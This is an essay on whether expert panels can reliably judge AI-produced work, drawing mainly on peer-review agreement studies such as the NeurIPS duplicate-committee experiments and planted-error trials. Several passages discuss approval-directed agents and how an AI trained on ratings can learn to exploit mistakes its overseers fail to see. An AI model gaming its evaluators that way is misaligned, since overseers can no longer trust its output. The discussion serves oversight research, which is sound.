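# Expert Panels as Evaluators of AI Work: Disagreement, Aggregation and the Reliability of Peer Review

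## What a panel of experts could add to a single expert

An expert panel is two or more specialists who judge the same work and whose judgements are combined into one verdict. Journals use panels to choose which papers to publish, funding agencies use them to rank grant applications, and hospitals use them to plan the treatment of difficult cancers. AI companies have begun to use them too, because their models now produce proofs and plans that are too long for one specialist to check or that span more fields than one person knows. It is less clear what the extra experts contribute. A panel might be able to judge work that none of its members could judge alone, or it might only give a more consistent verdict on work that each of them could already judge.

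Experts can be satisfied with a proof they do not fully understand. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, meaning that a set of equations physicists have long used has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five outside physicists before publishing it. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a sceptical post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, lists them as David Gross, who led the group, and Jaffe, Douglas, Klebanov and Nekrasov. On November 10 the five declared themselves satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked that a second version of the proof, about a million lines of code in the language Lean, corresponded to the problem. Lean lets a computer verify each logical step. The physicists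 said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 written pages.

A machine had checked the logic, so the panel had a narrower job than ordinary referees. Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement captures the intended theorem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) audited its own statement by hand with one of the original paper's authors. Experts can disagree on this point. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, from the same Columbia blog, objects that the official description of the prize problem rules out the weak kind of existence that the model proved. Jaffe, one of the five who accepted the result, co-wrote that description.

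Most expert work has no equivalent of Lean. Suppose an AI drafts a treatment plan for a patient with lung cancer, failing kidneys and an irregular heartbeat. An oncologist can judge the chemotherapy, a kidney specialist the doses and a cardiologist the risk to the heart, but no program can check the plan as Lean checks a proof. The patient's progress becomes clear only months later, and it is weak evidence of whether a different plan would have done better. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses handing research and strategy over to AI systems. It is largely about work like this, open-ended tasks with poor feedback where "we can't check the AI's output effectively".

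People hope to judge such work anyway because checking is often easier than making. Anyone can multiply two large primes to confirm that they are the factors of a given number, though finding those factors may take a computer years. A referee can follow a proof she would never have thought of. But how much easier checking is varies greatly between tasks. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably made moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. This did not matter, because the score at the end of the game showed whether it had played well. The treatment plan has no final score, so people have to rely mostly on the experts' opinion of it.

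The quality of that opinion matters especially for an AI guided by human approval. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano thought this safer than giving the agent a goal, because an agent with a slightly wrong goal can end up working against the people trying to correct it. But an approval-directed agent acts only when an action looks good both to itself and to the overseer, so its decisions are no better than the weaker of the two could make. Christiano later gave the example of an AI that justifies a particle accelerator design with physics nobody can follow. People can either approve the design without understanding it or reject it and lose whatever it had to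 offer. An overseer may also rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and an agent that searches for high ratings may find such actions. Replacing the overseer with a panel raises the limit on the agent's decisions only if the panel can judge things that a single overseer cannot.

### Precision, coverage and reach

A panel could improve on a single expert in three ways, and it helps to give them names.

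*Precision* is a reduction in random error. Every judge's scores vary a little, so the same referee might give a paper 6 out of 10 on Monday and 7 on Friday. If four judges make random errors that are independent and equally large, the average of their scores has half the typical error of one judge's score. This is useful, particularly when a funding agency has to set a cutoff among many proposals with similar scores. But a single expert could in principle get the same benefit by judging the work four times and forgetting it in between, because precision only improves the measurement of an opinion that the expert could already form.

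A panel could add *coverage*, the representation of more fields. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* shows why a single expert may need it. Yuen is a theoretical computer scientist, and OpenAI's proof answered a question in his own area, about how quickly the chance of winning falls when two players who share quantum entanglement must play many copies of a game at once. Even so, he could not tell whether some broader theory would have made the approach obvious. He spent about an hour putting such questions to ChatGPT, which answered in a mixture of vocabulary from physics, operator algebra and quantum information, and he ended by asking to hear from experts who find the calculations familiar. His request may go unanswered. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, mathematicians in one field can often barely understand the abstracts of papers in another, and some research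 areas have fewer than a dozen people. When Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, wanted a proof checked in 2020, he turned to the people who formalise mathematics by computer because no one else knew the area well enough to confirm it.

*Reach* is the ability to give correct verdicts on work that no member could judge alone. Coverage helps with this but does not guarantee it. In the treatment plan, suppose the kidney specialist knows that the patient cannot tolerate more than 50 milligrams of the main drug, and the oncologist knows that the drug does nothing for this tumour below 80 milligrams. Neither fact alone is a reason to reject the plan, but together they show that no dose is both tolerable and effective. A panel that combines them can reach a verdict that neither doctor could have reached alone. Now suppose the two doctors send in separate reports. The kidney specialist approves the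 plan on condition that someone lowers the dose, the oncologist approves the drug, and the chair counts two approvals. The panel then has no reach, although its coverage is the same as before.

Coverage and reach widen the range of work that people can evaluate, but precision does not. Precision and reach are hard to separate when every member has only a faint idea of the answer, because enough faint, independent ideas may add up to a sound verdict. If a panel beats its *average* member, that does not demonstrate reach, because the panel may only have cancelled out careless slips. A test of reach should compare the panel with its best member, on work that this member gets wrong or cannot decide alone. The test also needs trustworthy answers to score against. In "sandwiching" experiments, where non-experts supervise a model that outperforms them, experts supply these answers.

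### Agreement and being right

The reliability of a verdict is easily confused with its validity. *Reliability* is how closely independent judges of the same work agree, and *validity* is how closely a verdict matches the truth about the work.

Adding members to a panel does not remove a *shared error*, a mistake that panel members tend to make together. For example, two referees might each read the same 100 proofs, of which 50 are sound, and without realizing it accept the 50 that are well written and reject the 50 that are clumsy. If half of the well-written proofs are sound, the referees agree on all 100 cases, so their reliability is perfect, but they are right on only 50, the score expected from tossing coins. A third referee with the same taste would not change the panel's verdicts.

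Experts sometimes get hard questions wrong, even in their own specialities. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes a test for AI models built by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague. They used unpublished results contributed by other physicists, each about a day's work for someone at the top of the field. The contributors' solutions served as the *reference answers*, the answers treated as correct for scoring. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched nearly 90% of them. When Raju's team showed the model the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked where it had gone wrong, it instead found subtle errors in those solutions, and its true score turned out to be 49 out of 50. The original figure had measured agreement with the contributors, but it looked like a measure of accuracy until the team examined the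 remaining problems. Several physicists working through each problem might have caught the individual authors' mistakes.

Studies of panels mostly report reliability (how much the judges agree) rather than validity (whether they are right), because agreement can be measured by adding a second judge, without knowing the correct answer.

The simplest measure of agreement is *percent agreement*, the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when both judges favor the same verdict nearly every time. If two referees each accept 90 of 100 papers at random, they will both accept about 81 and both reject about 1, so they will agree on about 82% of the papers.

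*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose the two referees agree on 84 of the 100 papers. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is only slightly better than chance. If each referee had accepted half of the papers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% would have given a kappa of 0.68. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and kappas from two studies with very different acceptance rates are not strictly comparable.

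For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works rather than from the judges. If differences between works contribute a variance of 2, and differences between judges together with their random errors contribute 6, the ICC for a single judge's score is 2 / (2 + 6), or 0.25. Averaging four judges' scores divides the 6 by four, which raises the ICC to 2 / (2 + 1.5), or 0.57. Studies call both figures the ICC, so readers have to check which one is being reported. *Krippendorff's alpha* compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of judges, several kinds of scale and data with missing ratings.

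None of these numbers measures validity, but they do limit how high it can be. When two referees give opposite verdicts on whether a proof is sound, exactly one of them is right, so referees who disagree on 16 of 100 proofs have an average accuracy of at most 92%. Their average accuracy could be as low as 8%, because they could both be wrong on the other 84. High agreement is therefore compatible with almost any level of accuracy. Shared errors can even raise the agreement statistics. If every judge on a panel favours long papers, the ICC formula counts the effect of length as a genuine difference between the papers, and the panel appears more reliable than it would without the bias.

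### The argument for panels

People who propose a panel for work beyond any single expert seldom spell out their reasoning. Written as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Every part of the work lies within some member's competence.
2. Members are usually right about what they are competent to judge, and their errors are not shared.
3. Combining the members' verdicts keeps what the competent members know.
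4. All this still holds when someone, or some training process, has selected the work for its ability to win approval.

If all four are true, the panel can reach correct verdicts on work that no member could judge alone.

Premise 1 is about coverage, and "part" has to include the connections between parts. In the treatment plan, someone on the panel must be able to see the conflict between the tolerable dose and the effective dose, which belongs to neither kidney medicine nor oncology. Premise 2 requires that the members be good judges and that, when one errs, the others don't tend to err in the same direction.

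Premise 3 concerns *aggregation*, which is any rule that turns several judgements into one, such as a majority vote or a weighted average. If one cardiologist on a panel of five sees that the plan will stop the patient's heart, the other four can outvote the cardiologist under simple majority rule. *Adjudication*, in which a further judge or a discussion settles the disagreement, gives the cardiologist a chance to persuade the others, but a confident colleague may also talk the cardiologist out of the objection. The premise requires the panel's final judgement to reflect what the cardiologist knows, whatever procedure the panel uses.

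Work by an AI may differ on premise 4 from the work that panels have traditionally judged. When a tired doctor drafts a treatment plan, the mistakes don't depend on what reviewers will notice. But training a model on reviewers' ratings strengthens whatever the reviewers liked, including any mistakes they failed to see. The argument holds only if the panel also judges that model's plans correctly.

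## How often two sets of peer reviewers reach the same verdict

Most of the evidence on expert panels comes from peer review, because journals, conferences and funding agencies routinely ask several specialists to judge the same work and keep their scores. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts. Where the studies reported Cohen's kappa, the mean was 0.17. At that level, two referees who each accept half of the papers they read would agree on 58 or 59 papers in every 100, compared with 50 by chance.

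The true figures are probably lower still. Larger studies found less agreement, with the expected ICC falling from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500. Bornmann and colleagues attribute this to publication bias, since small studies are less likely to be published if they find poor agreement. A simpler model that gives the large studies more weight lowers the mean ICC to 0.23. The data showed no more agreement among natural scientists than among social scientists, even though natural scientists share more theory. That test was weak, as only seven of its 44 coefficients came from the natural sciences.

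These figures describe individual reviewers. An editor acts on the combined verdict of several, and combining verdicts reduces random error, so two committees should agree more often than two individual reviewers. Measuring the difference requires two committees to review the same papers independently from start to finish, which takes a lot of extra work. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has run this experiment twice.

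### One paper, two committees

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs of the 2014 conference. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two groups, also at random, and split the area chairs (the senior researchers who oversee the reviews) by hand so that both groups covered the same expertise. Each committee gave every paper at least three reviewers and reached its own decision, and the authors answered each set of reviews separately. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the results were:

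| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 of the 166 papers, or 74%, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Committee 1 accepted 26% of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 27%. If they had chosen papers at random at those rates, they would both have accepted about 7% and both rejected about 54%, for a chance agreement of 61%. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33.

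The disagreement looks much larger among accepted papers alone. Of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, Committee 2 rejected 21, and of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted, Committee 1 rejected 22. A different set of reviewers would have replaced about half of the conference programme. Before the results came out, Cortes had guessed that the committees would split on 25% of papers and Lawrence had guessed 20%, while the median public forecast was about 30%. The actual figure of 26% was close to these forecasts, but the results still shocked people because most of the discussion was about the accepted papers. The sample of accepted papers was small, so Cortes and Lawrence estimated only that a second committee would confirm between 38% and 62% of acceptances.

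Still, the committees did much better than chance. Lawrence's *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* compares their decisions with those expected from two committees that each accept a quarter of the papers at random. The random committees would both accept about 10 papers and disagree on 62, while the real committees both accepted 22 and disagreed on 43.

In the table, Committee 2 confirmed 82% of Committee 1's rejections but only 51% of its acceptances. This difference comes entirely from rejections being more common, so it is not evidence that reviewers recognise bad papers more reliably than good ones. A committee that rejected 73% of papers at random would confirm about 73% of another committee's rejections and 27% of its acceptances. For both rejections and acceptances, Committee 2's result was about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

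The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. If each paper had a right verdict, one committee was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average accuracy was at most 87%. That is not very reassuring, because if a quarter of the papers deserved a place, rejecting all of them would have been 75% accurate.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the reviewers' own opinions. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's usual strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once strictness is removed, about half of the remaining variation is opinion that other reviewers do not share, so two reviewers' scores for the same paper should have a correlation of 0.50.

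Cortes and Lawrence compare this with the correlation between the two committees' average scores, which was 0.55, and treat the two figures as consistent. But averages of three scores should correlate more strongly than single scores. With these variances, the correlation between two such averages would be 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. Working backwards from 0.55 gives a correlation of about 0.29 between single reviewers on different committees, slightly below the ICC that Bornmann and colleagues found for journals. The observed correlation is probably lower than the model predicts because reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers. If they moved towards one another's scores, this would have raised the model's estimate of the variance between papers.

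### The 2021 repeat and the cost of being selective

By 2021 NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions a year, and many researchers thought that growth had made its reviewing more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the earlier experiment on 882 papers without telling the reviewers about it. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, where random committees with the same acceptance rates would have disagreed on 35.1%. Kappa was about 0.34. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Agreement was no better than in the earlier experiment, but it was not much worse.

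The fall in disagreement from 26% to 23% is probably not real. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreements although no committee ruled on them. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and finds disagreement on 26.6% of the remaining papers, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.31. Authors tend to withdraw papers that reviewers disliked, and both committees would probably have rejected most of these, so the fairest figure lies between 23% and 26.6%.

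Beygelzimer and colleagues also estimated how often the committees would have split at other acceptance rates. Area chairs had marked which of their decisions could move up or down a category, so the team could shift the threshold and recount the splits. The last column below gives the reduction in splits relative to random committees, which is almost the same as kappa.

| Acceptance rate | Acceptances the other committee would reject | The same for random committees | Reduction in splits |
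| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1% (talks and "spotlight" papers only) | 88.8% | 96.9% | 8% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 25% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% | 35% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 35% |

Some of the pattern is arithmetic, because two committees that each pick very few papers will seldom pick the same ones by luck. But the last column allows for luck, and it still falls from 35% to 8% as the conference becomes stricter. The probable explanation is that strong papers differ less from one another than reviewers' scores for any one of them do. A paper then needs good luck as well as quality to reach the top few percent, and a second committee hands out the luck differently. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and spotlights, the other chose 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. (Area chairs also picked these papers for their appeal to a broad audience, so the top row may exaggerate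 how much committees disagree about quality.)

At that strictest threshold, the committees agreed on more than 94% of papers, nearly all of which neither had chosen. Members of a panel picking the best few from a large batch of AI-written proposals could have a similarly high rate of overall agreement while agreeing on almost none of their picks. Accepting more papers than NeurIPS did would have brought little benefit, since the committees' advantage over chance stayed at 35%.

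### Grant applications and newer data

Funding agencies also use peer reviewers to choose among applications. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Forty-three reviewers assessed applications from the same set of 25, and the researchers compared their individual scores and written critiques. They found no agreement among the reviewers. Two reviewers' scores for the same application differed about as much as scores for different applications. The reviewers also had no common way of converting strengths and weaknesses into a score, so a flaw might change one reviewer's score by two points and have no effect on another's. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

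*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme result from a much larger dataset of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The ICC for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. Correcting the scores for each reviewer's habitual harshness or leniency would have reduced the average disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement arose from how a particular reviewer reacted to a particular application.

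Researchers can now estimate how often two conference committees would disagree without duplicating the reviewing. Huang used the public scores from 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. Huang separated paper quality from reviewer noise in each year's scores, used past decisions to estimate which scores lead to acceptance, and then simulated two independent committees for every paper. The simulated committees reached different decisions on 20% to 25% of papers. This rate showed no robust trend over the nine years, although submissions grew about 24-fold.

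Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a check that most such estimates don't get. With four reviewers per paper, the usual number there, the method predicted disagreement on 21.9% of papers. The actual figure was 26.6% of the papers that received a decision. The public ICLR scores were recorded after the reviewers' discussion, so the method has the same weakness as the 2014 calculation and probably counts some of the reviewers' influence on one another as paper quality. It also leaves out randomness in the area chair's final decision, and adding that raised the prediction to 25.7%. The ICLR estimate of 20% to 25% is therefore more likely too low than too high.

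Another way to measure agreement is to take two papers and ask which one reviewers prefer. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in computer science, physics, medicine and the social sciences, to get a human benchmark for an AI model trained to predict scientists' ratings. A second reviewer shared the first one's preference 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The "first reviewer" was usually a different person for each paper, so differences in strictness lower the figure, and Bao and colleagues treat it as a minimum.

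An agreement rate of 61% is nearly the same result as an ICC of 0.34. If scores follow a bell curve and ties are ignored, two reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.34 will prefer the same one of two papers 61% of the time. Data from journals before 2009 and from conferences up to 2025 therefore point to a similar level of agreement between individual reviewers.

All these calculations assume that a score means the same thing in every research area. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026, sorted into 219 topics. Among papers with an average score of about 5.0, the acceptance rate was 52.6% in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% in the five least favoured. Those are the extremes of 55 topics, and with around 80 papers in each, chance alone would produce a considerable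 gap. In 2026 the median gap between two topics at that score was 6.18 percentage points. The overall test is more informative. It found that topic helps predict acceptance even when score and year are known (p = 0.018).

Xu and colleagues do not conclude that any topic gets unfair treatment. Reviewers in one area may be more generous, and the chairs may know this and adjust for it. But generosity shared by a field's reviewers inflates the ICC, as a shared taste for long papers would, so reliability figures pooled across fields may be somewhat too high. On a panel that covers several specialities, a 6 from the statisticians may also not be the same grade as a 6 from the biologists.

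### Which disagreements have an innocent explanation

Defenders of peer review reply that low agreement does not always mean poor judgement. The works may be too similar to tell apart, the decision may force a yes or no on papers that deserve neither, or an editor may have chosen reviewers because they notice different things. Each explanation applies to some of the evidence.

The ICC falls when the works are closer in quality, even if reviewers are just as careful. In the earlier example, the variance was 2 between works and 6 from the judges, which gave an ICC of 0.25. If removing the weak works cut the variance between works to 0.5, the ICC would drop to 0.5 / 6.5, or 0.08. This is probably the main reason for Pier and colleagues' result. According to UW–Madison, where the research took place, the NIH had funded every application in the experiment, some immediately and some after revision.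 The experiment shows that reviewers could not rank good proposals, but it is weak evidence about whether they could tell good proposals from bad ones.

The Norwegian data clearly show the same effect. Reviewers' scores differed by the fewest points at the Foundation Dam, but it also had the lowest ICC of the four funders, because its applications all received similar scores. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union research fellowships and training grants, reports very high agreement between reviewers and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain it. Reviewers who give almost every proposal a high mark will be close in points whether or not they can tell which proposals are better.

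*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports that several of the studies with low ICCs had used a restricted set of applications, such as the top 18%, and that a reanalysis of full ranges gave ICCs of 0.6 or more. Those values are for the averaged scores of several reviewers. If there were three per application, an ICC of 0.6 for the average corresponds to 0.33 for one reviewer, which is the level Bornmann and colleagues found for journals. Full pools of applications can also give lower figures, and *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reports an ICC of 0.26 for 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. So a narrow range can explain an ICC near zero, but not one of 0.2 to 0.35 across all applications. It also can't explain the disagreement in the NeurIPS experiments, which drew their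 papers at random from all submissions.

A fair number of the NeurIPS splits arose because chairs had to either accept or reject borderline papers. In 2021, some area chairs noted that a paper they accepted could just as well be rejected, or the reverse. If such decisions are counted as agreeing with the other committee, the share of split papers falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they said their own committee had been right, and in 7% they said the other committee had been right.

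The cut-off leaves much of the disagreement unexplained. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite conclusions. The ICC and the 61% figure do not involve a cut-off, so it cannot explain why they are low. Reviewers also disagreed when they had no quota to fill. Each committee could flag as many papers as it liked for ethical review, and one flagged 23 while the other flagged 22, but they had only 3 in common.

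Low agreement can be useful when reviewers have different expertise. An editor might send a medical paper to a statistician, who finds the sample too small, and to a clinician, who finds the question important. Their scores will differ, but the editor will learn more than she would have from two clinicians. Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that researchers who treat low agreement as damning overlook this kind of appropriate disagreement. Bornmann and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar, who considered too much agreement a sign that reviewers were redundant.

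Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers with more expertise agree more often. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject would agree more than general panel members, but found about 15% more disagreement among them, although these experts may also have received the more complex applications. In an Australian trial, a few expert readers each read every proposal in their subfield. With about four readers per proposal, the reliability of their ratings of the applicants reached 0.88, far above the usual figures, perhaps because all the readers were comparing the same set of people. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of more expert reviewers and pairs of less expert reviewers agreed about equally often on which applications deserved funding.

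Differences in expertise explain disagreement between individual reviewers, but the NeurIPS experiments compared committees. If a committee successfully combines the knowledge of its statistician and its clinician, another committee with the same mix of expertise should usually reach the same verdict, however much the members disagree among themselves. Random assignment may have given a paper the right specialist on only one of the two committees. In that case the verdict depended on chance, which is the kind of unreliability that matters to an author. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly argue that a funding decision is unstable if it would change with a different set of reviewers, whatever the reason.

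Cortes and Lawrence are less troubled by this. They argue that if reviewers will make mistakes anyway, it is better for the mistakes to vary, because otherwise every committee would turn away the same kind of paper. This is a good argument when authors can resubmit to another conference, but it is less reassuring when a single hospital panel decides a patient's case.

Area chairs reported that in some of the 2021 splits, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or earlier work that had already done the same thing. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what it considered a fatal flaw. A narrow range of quality or an awkward cut-off does not excuse missing a fatal flaw. If a committee missed one because it lacked the right expertise, then at least three reviewers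 and an area chair did not provide enough coverage.

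## Whether reviewers catch errors and recognise good work

Two committees can agree on a paper and both be wrong, so measuring how often reviewers are right requires evidence that does not come from the reviewers. Researchers can test whether reviewers find flaws by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. Testing whether reviewers recognise good work takes longer, often years, because researchers have to see how other scientists respond to it. Reviewers miss most planted errors, and their scores are poor predictors of which of the better papers and proposals will become influential, though the second result is much harder to interpret.

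### Planted errors

In a 1998 trial, Godlee took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, wrote eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of them. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made any difference to the number of weaknesses they found.

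The BMJ, a British medical journal, later ran a larger experiment to see whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. After they had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group got no training. The second paper followed two to three months after the training and the third about six months after it.

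Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, according to Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. Training helped a little:

| | Control group | Workshop | Self-teaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major errors found, second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found, third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
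| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

The trained reviewers found at most one more error than the control group, and on the third paper the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. About four in five of them had expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded only that training may slightly help reviewers detect errors.

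Training had a clearer effect on reviewers' recommendations. All three papers were bad enough to reject, yet about a quarter of the control group did not reject the second one. Only 8% of the self-taught group made that mistake, and the group was still more likely than the control group to reject the third paper. The trial included no good papers, so it can't show whether the training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher.

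Counts of planted errors may understate what reviewers notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, recalls reviewing a paper with eight planted errors for the BMJ, probably the one from the 1998 trial. She listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their own reviewers may also have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper. This can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed that a paper's randomisation was biased, compared with under 40% of the others.

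How many errors reviewers need to catch also depends on what the review is for. If a paper has nine errors, finding three fatal ones is enough to reject it. But a hospital that wants to correct an AI's treatment plan and then use it needs to know about every error in it.

### What three reviewers would find together

A panel should catch more errors than one reviewer. Suppose each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others. The chance that three reviewers all miss it is 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or 36%. Together they would find 64% of the errors, or 5.7 of the nine on average.

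That figure is too high, because some errors are hard for every reviewer to spot. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of spotting each of three easy errors and an 8% chance of spotting each of the six hard ones. The average reviewer still finds 2.58 of the nine errors, but three reviewers together now find 4.2, because they mostly report the same easy ones. Ten reviewers would together find 6.4 errors, compared with 8.7 if all nine were equally difficult.

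Both calculations also assume that the editor acts on an objection even if only one reviewer raised it. If the editor acted only on objections raised by at least two of the three reviewers, the panel would catch 1.8 errors in the equal-difficulty case, fewer than a single reviewer finds alone.

Real errors vary greatly in difficulty. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave 260 readers a published study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure. It contained 39 unplanted discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. One table gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. Although readers were told to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures, the average reader found under 5% of them, and 62% found none.

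Of the 260 readers, 82% missed the most noticeable discrepancy. None noticed that the paper implied a patient had a negative score on a heart failure scale with no negative values. If all 39 discrepancies had been equally easy to find, the chance of every reader missing a particular one would have been about four in a million.

Half of these readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent only 20 minutes on the task, so the low average is weak evidence of how well careful referees perform. Readers who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes did only modestly better, finding 11.5% of the discrepancies. One reader, however, found 26 of the 39. It would take at least 23 average readers, working independently, to find that many between them. An editor who can identify such a reader therefore gains more by adding that reader to the panel than by adding several average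 ones.

### Human and AI reviewers of the same papers

Planted-error experiments measure how many flaws reviewers find, but not how many of their objections are mistaken. An editor who acts on an objection raised by only one reviewer needs to know both. The best evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which compares human reviewers with AI ones. (Conferences have begun to use AI reviewers. AAAI, a large AI conference, had AI review all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting.) The researchers recruited 45 scientists to judge the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, most of them from *Nature Communications*.

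The team split the journals' own reviews into individual criticisms. They then had three AI models review the version of each paper posted before peer review. The models could read the supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, and each could make at most five criticisms. Scientists from the relevant subfields spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

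| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Criticisms judged correct, significant and well evidenced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

So most objections are sound, even those of the worst human reviewer, and an editor who discarded every point that only one reviewer made would lose many sound ones. The models were wrong more often than the best human but raised more important points. This comparison disadvantages the models, because the scientists picked the best reviewer after reading all the reviews, and an editor has to choose reviewers beforehand. But the limit of five criticisms may have helped the models by letting them leave out their weaker points, whereas the human reviews averaged nearly nine. All three models are now several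 versions old, so the table is a better guide to human reviewers than to current AI.

The scientists' judgements served as the reference answers, and they were not very reliable. A second scientist judged 908 of the criticisms and agreed with the first about whether they were correct in 85.8% of cases. But both scientists called most criticisms correct, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 80%, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82 and is less sensitive to such lopsided ratings. The high AC1 mainly reflects agreement about the correct criticisms. The published figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. The gap of six percentage points between GPT-5.2 and the best human is therefore less certain than it looks, especially because the models' criticisms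 had quotations attached, a distinctive format that could have influenced the judges.

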